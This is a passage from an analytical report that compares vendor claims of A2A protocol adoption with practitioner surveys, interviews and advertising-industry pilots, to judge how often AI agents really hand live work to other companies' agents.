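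In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) repeats the figure of 150, adds mobile phones to the list of uses and drops insurance. Ten days later, A2A Protocol published its own announcement, citing that post for the number of supporters. The three statements therefore amount to one source, and everyone involved wants the protocol to succeed.

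The number also shows little about recent growth. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (Dubach, 2026) reports that A2A had passed 150 partner organisations by July 2025, three months after it launched with about 50. The total may have risen well above 150 since then, but the announcements of April and August 2026 still give 150 as the minimum.

### Support, products and production

The announcements combine four claims that call for different evidence.

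| Claim | What it means | Evidence in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Support | An organisation endorses the protocol | A total of more than 150, with some names |
| Product integration | A software maker has added A2A to something it sells | Cloud platforms from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and business software from SAP, Salesforce and others |
| Production within one company | A company's own agents exchange real tasks | Names of industries |
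| Production between companies | One operator's agent gives real tasks to another operator's agent | Huawei's phone assistant and Tencent's WeChat |

Product integration is the best documented of the four, because anyone can read the manuals. An integration makes delegation possible but doesn't show that customers use it. Even a published Agent Card may not lead to a useful service. *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (Lane, 2026), part of a series on companies' cards, reports that most of the cards Lane examined had a single generic skill and came from the service that hosts the company's documentation. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, was an exception.

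The word "vendor" is also ambiguous. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A as a way for agents from different vendors to work together, but a vendor can be either a company that makes software or one that performs a service. Suppose the insurer buys a claims agent from Salesforce and an accounting agent from SAP, and the two exchange tasks over A2A. This would count as production use across vendors, even though the insurer operates and is responsible for both agents and no case leaves the company.

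### Accounts from people who build and run agents

The people whom Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 described much more cautious use. Reid and colleagues found two common kinds of deployment. Agents for employees write code, do research or arrange meetings, and a person or a program can check their output. Agents for customers do narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook. An insurer's customer-facing agent might read the driver's photographs and explain her policy, but it would not hire an assessor.

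Reid and colleagues had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents from different business functions through an explicit protocol. Even the startups they knew of mostly supplied tightly scoped agents. Suppliers often send engineers to adapt an agent inside the customer's organisation, and a quick change of provider would have to avoid that kind of human work.

The ten people thanked for these consultations may represent fewer than ten organisations. If one organisation in ten had designed its agents to coordinate, a random sample of ten would miss all of them 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent if half had done so. Even a random sample of this size could rule out only a widespread practice, and Reid and colleagues did not choose their contacts at random. The Australian government paid for the work. Because the work was about the risk from interacting agents,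 the team had little reason to understate how often agents interact.

The consultations also found that consumers' own agents have begun to use customer-service systems, without any company having arranged it. For example, the driver's agent might ask the insurer's claims service about her courtesy car. The two agents would then be communicating although neither had delegated the claim to the other.

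A larger study of developers had similar findings. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that 306 practitioners completed between July and October 2025. The main results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or in pilot use, and the number of answers varies by question because every question was optional. The paper also reports interviews with 20 development teams, 14 with systems in production and six with pilots.

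Of 60 systems, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. A system can delegate within ten steps, since sending a claim to an assessor can be a single step. But moving the claim after a failure would take several more, and a person would probably intervene during the move.

The developers of 67 systems also said who mainly used them. The main users were employees for 52 per cent of the systems, outside customers for 40 per cent, and other software for about 8 per cent, or five systems. That software could belong to the same company. This is the study's closest evidence on work for outside agents, but it does not show whether the systems send work to other companies. A system used mainly by employees could still do so.

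The interviews make frequent hiring seem unlikely. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of work in advance. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain approval from health insurers, which is similar to the work of a claims service. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The team only finds out later whether the agent was right, from financial losses or delays for patients. Because this feedback is so slow, software would struggle to estimate the success rates in the switching rule before it had to choose a provider.

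Some teams found it hard to replace even the model inside their own agent. They had adapted their instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, and a newer model could break the system, so one team kept old models running beside the new ones. OpenRouter avoids this problem by default because it moves a request to another host of the same model. A company that replaced an outside assessor would have less control, because the successor might use a different model with different instructions.

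Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through events and an online course at Berkeley and through their own professional networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The funders included Google, Amazon, IBM and SAP, which all sell agent products. The sample therefore probably favoured technically ambitious developers, which makes the amount of human control more striking than it would be among reluctant users. However, the data are from 2025, before A2A reached version 1.0, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole field.

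*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) instead covers 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Its website reports that 20 of the 30 supported MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, including 12 of the 13 products for business workflows. That shows how many agents could look up a door panel in a catalogue, but not how many give tasks to another company's agent. Developers can build such exchanges on top of MCP, as the advertising industry has done.

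The AI Agent Index's selection rules limit what it can show about insurance claims. A product had to be publicly available, usable without special development and suitable for general purposes. A specialist damage assessor would fail the last requirement, however many insurers used it. The index is more useful for judging how independent a reserve assessor would be, since most of the products rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

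### Phone assistants, shopping and protein research

Huawei and Tencent provide the clearest named example of A2A between companies. Huawei uses the protocol to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones, with agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to Celia and other phone makers' assistants, so people can send messages and start calls through them.

If the driver asked Celia to send her garage a WeChat message, her request would pass from Huawei's software to Tencent's. The Agentic AI Foundation says the process uses dual authorisation but does not explain who gives the two approvals. Huawei and Tencent arranged the connection themselves, and it is fixed. If WeChat's agent failed, Celia could not deliver the message through another company, just as a card network cannot choose a different bank for a customer's card. The case is also tiny, because it ends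 when the message arrives and leaves no unfinished work for another provider to take over.

PayPal and Google Cloud are working on a system in which a shopper's agent and a merchant's agent use A2A to discuss products, prices and delivery, while AP2 supplies the authorisation to pay. An order placed this way would be a live case, with money, goods and a promised delivery date. But the foundation's post describes the work as ongoing (the two companies "are extending" A2A into commerce), and it names no merchant and gives no count of completed orders.

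It also leaves open who would admit a merchant and whether software could replace one. Before payment, the shopper's agent could easily replace a merchant by buying elsewhere. After payment, it would first have to cancel the order and recover the money.

For A2A's first anniversary, Google gave the example of FoldRun, an agent that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist can give it a protein sequence, and FoldRun selects from several prediction models and adjusts the settings as results come in.

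BicycleTx, the biotechnology company named in the post, was still evaluating FoldRun as a design partner. The prediction models FoldRun chooses among are tools, so BicycleTx would rely on the same agent whichever one it used. If FoldRun itself had an outage, the company's scientists would have no substitute.

### Agents that buy and sell advertising

Advertising offers better evidence that live cases cross between companies. Each case is a campaign with a budget, dates, an intended audience and a promise to show the advertisements. A buyer's agent turns the advertiser's brief into a structured request. A seller's agent proposes suitable advertising space, and the campaign starts once both sides agree. Many of the companies involved use the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), a set of messages built on MCP that can also run over A2A.

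Magnite (2026), whose software helps publishers sell advertising, tested its seller agent in December 2025 with a buyer agent from the technology company Scope3. The advertising company MiQ says it started one of the first live AdCP purchases with Magnite's agent that month. EMARKETER's *Agentic ad buying takes shape as standards and expectations emerge* describes a pilot television campaign that the French pharmaceutical company Pierre Fabre ran in the United States for its Avène skincare brand. The campaign used seller agents from Swivel and buyer agents from Olyzon.

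These were real campaigns, but Magnite calls the approach "extremely early" and much of the workflow conceptual. This is fairly credible, since a company with a product to promote has little reason to understate its progress. The accounts name the partners and describe how the agents would work together, but they don't report what happened when an agent failed or whether a buyer ever moved a campaign to another seller.

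People had also approved the partners. Swivel and Olyzon had formed a partnership before the pilot. The Weather Company, another early user, allows only approved partners to browse its advertising space through its seller agent, and a person checks the agent's stated availability and price (AdExchanger, *What Does A Beta Test Of A Sell-Side Agent Look Like?*). TeqBlaze, which sells advertising software, runs a test environment in which a seller approves or rejects each offer and no deal goes through without a person's signature, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Strengthening the sell-side voice in agentic advertising*.

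| Deployment | What passes between companies | Who approved the partner | Whether software can replace the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Tencent | A request to send a message or start a call | The two companies | No, because the message has to go through WeChat |
| PayPal and Google Cloud | An order, if the design goes into use | Not stated | Not stated |
| Magnite, Scope3 and MiQ | An advertising purchase | The companies that arranged the test | No replacement reported |
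| Swivel and Olyzon | A television campaign | The two companies, through a partnership | No replacement reported |
| The Weather Company | Requests for advertising space and proposed campaigns | The Weather Company, for each buyer | No replacement reported |

The Weather Company has something like a pool of approved customers. But the buyer delegates the work, so its software could choose between providers only if the buyer had several approved publishers. An agency connected to five publishers' agents could then send each new campaign to whichever made the best offer. Moving a campaign halfway through would be harder, because the second publisher would need to know which advertisements had already run and how much of the budget was left.

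Existing contracts also shape these deals. Hindustan Times' *AI-to-AI communication could change how ads are bought and sold* describes a report by the advertising software company ADvendio. According to the report, even if two agents agree on advertising space, the deal has to follow the agency's framework agreement, negotiated prices and spending commitments. ADvendio has an interest in this point because it sells systems for managing such terms, but the arrangement closely resembles the framework contract for the insurer's pool.

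Agents are economically attractive because they could make deals that are too small for a salesperson worthwhile, by lowering the cost of arranging each one. Patrick McCann of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, told AdExchanger that countless opportunities never go ahead because they are too small or too customised. Much of the saving disappears if a person must approve every deal, so the safeguards in the current tests limit the technology's intended benefit.

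### How much advertising the agents handle

In September 2026, Jochen Schlosser, chief technology and product officer at the advertising software company Adform, said that very little money passes through either of the industry's two agent protocols. One of them, AAMP, comes from the industry body IAB Tech Lab. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports his assessment and notes that he has an interest in the matter, because Adform sells software to both buyers and sellers of advertising and would have to pay engineers to support the protocols.

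Schlosser also estimates that custom integrations for deals with publishers' platforms take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 days on a shared standard. If so, the standard would cut the engineering work by at least 80 per cent, but ten working weeks would remain. The estimate comes from one company and covers only the technical connection, so vetting and contracts would take additional time.

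IAB Europe, the advertising industry's European trade body, surveyed 50 executives in the spring and summer of 2026. Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* (2026) reports the results. Eleven of the 29 respondents (38 per cent) who answered a question about uses of AI in advertising selected agentic buying and selling. Thirty-six of the 47 who answered a question about autonomy had either no agentic system in everyday use or one that people direct or plan alongside.

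Neither answer shows how many campaigns pass from one company's agent to another's. An advertiser's agent can buy space through an ordinary platform whose seller has no agent, or through a single platform that the advertiser's staff chose years ago. In either case, a respondent could truthfully report agentic buying even if the company had not changed how it selects or replaces its partners.

Advertising executives expected much wider use of agents than existed at the time. Digiday's *58% of ad execs expect agentic buying to hit scale* reports that 58 per cent expected agents to reach regular use or become a main way of trading in some markets within a year. The advertising groups WPP and Omnicom were testing buyer agents, while CNN and News UK were building agents to sell their advertising space. Companies building such agents have good reason to expect a market for them.

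Rijo (2026), in *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing*, also points out that the trade body and its members designed the study, and that in a group of 29, one answer moves the result by more than three percentage points. Eleven people are too few to conclude that 38 per cent of European advertising companies let agents trade. The survey is better evidence of a large gap between what these executives have and what they expect.

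### Whether the accounts conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement disappears when each account is matched to a degree of delegation. The advertising pilots and the link between Huawei and Tencent are consistent with the rarity Reid and colleagues found, because a few fixed links can exist while most companies have none. The claim that A2A is in production use in several industries would be true even if only one company in each industry used it. Product support can also be widespread while use is rare, because a cloud platform may offer a feature that few customers switch on.

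The reports on insurance and financial services are harder to reconcile. The Linux Foundation reported production use in both, but Reid and colleagues spoke to people in both a few months later and had not seen companies connect agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Their sample may have missed the companies concerned, or the foundation may have counted connections within a single department or between two software products. Naming one insurer and describing one exchange would show which explanation is right.

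Companies may also have reasons not to disclose real handovers. An insurer might not want customers to know how many outside systems handle a claim, or competitors to learn which assessor performs best. Publicity is therefore biased in two directions, because suppliers announce tests early and the companies that use their products may never describe later routine use.

A survey could reduce the uncertainty by asking operators about events instead of adoption. It could ask how many live cases their software sent to another operator's system last month, and for how many of those it chose between at least two providers. It could also ask how many cases changed provider after work had begun, how many minutes people spent on each change, and whether anyone had approved the new provider beforehand. An insurer with a fixed link might report 10,000 claims sent and no choices between providers, while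 one with a working pool of assessors might report 500 changes of assessor. Both would answer yes if the survey asked only whether they used agents that work with other companies.
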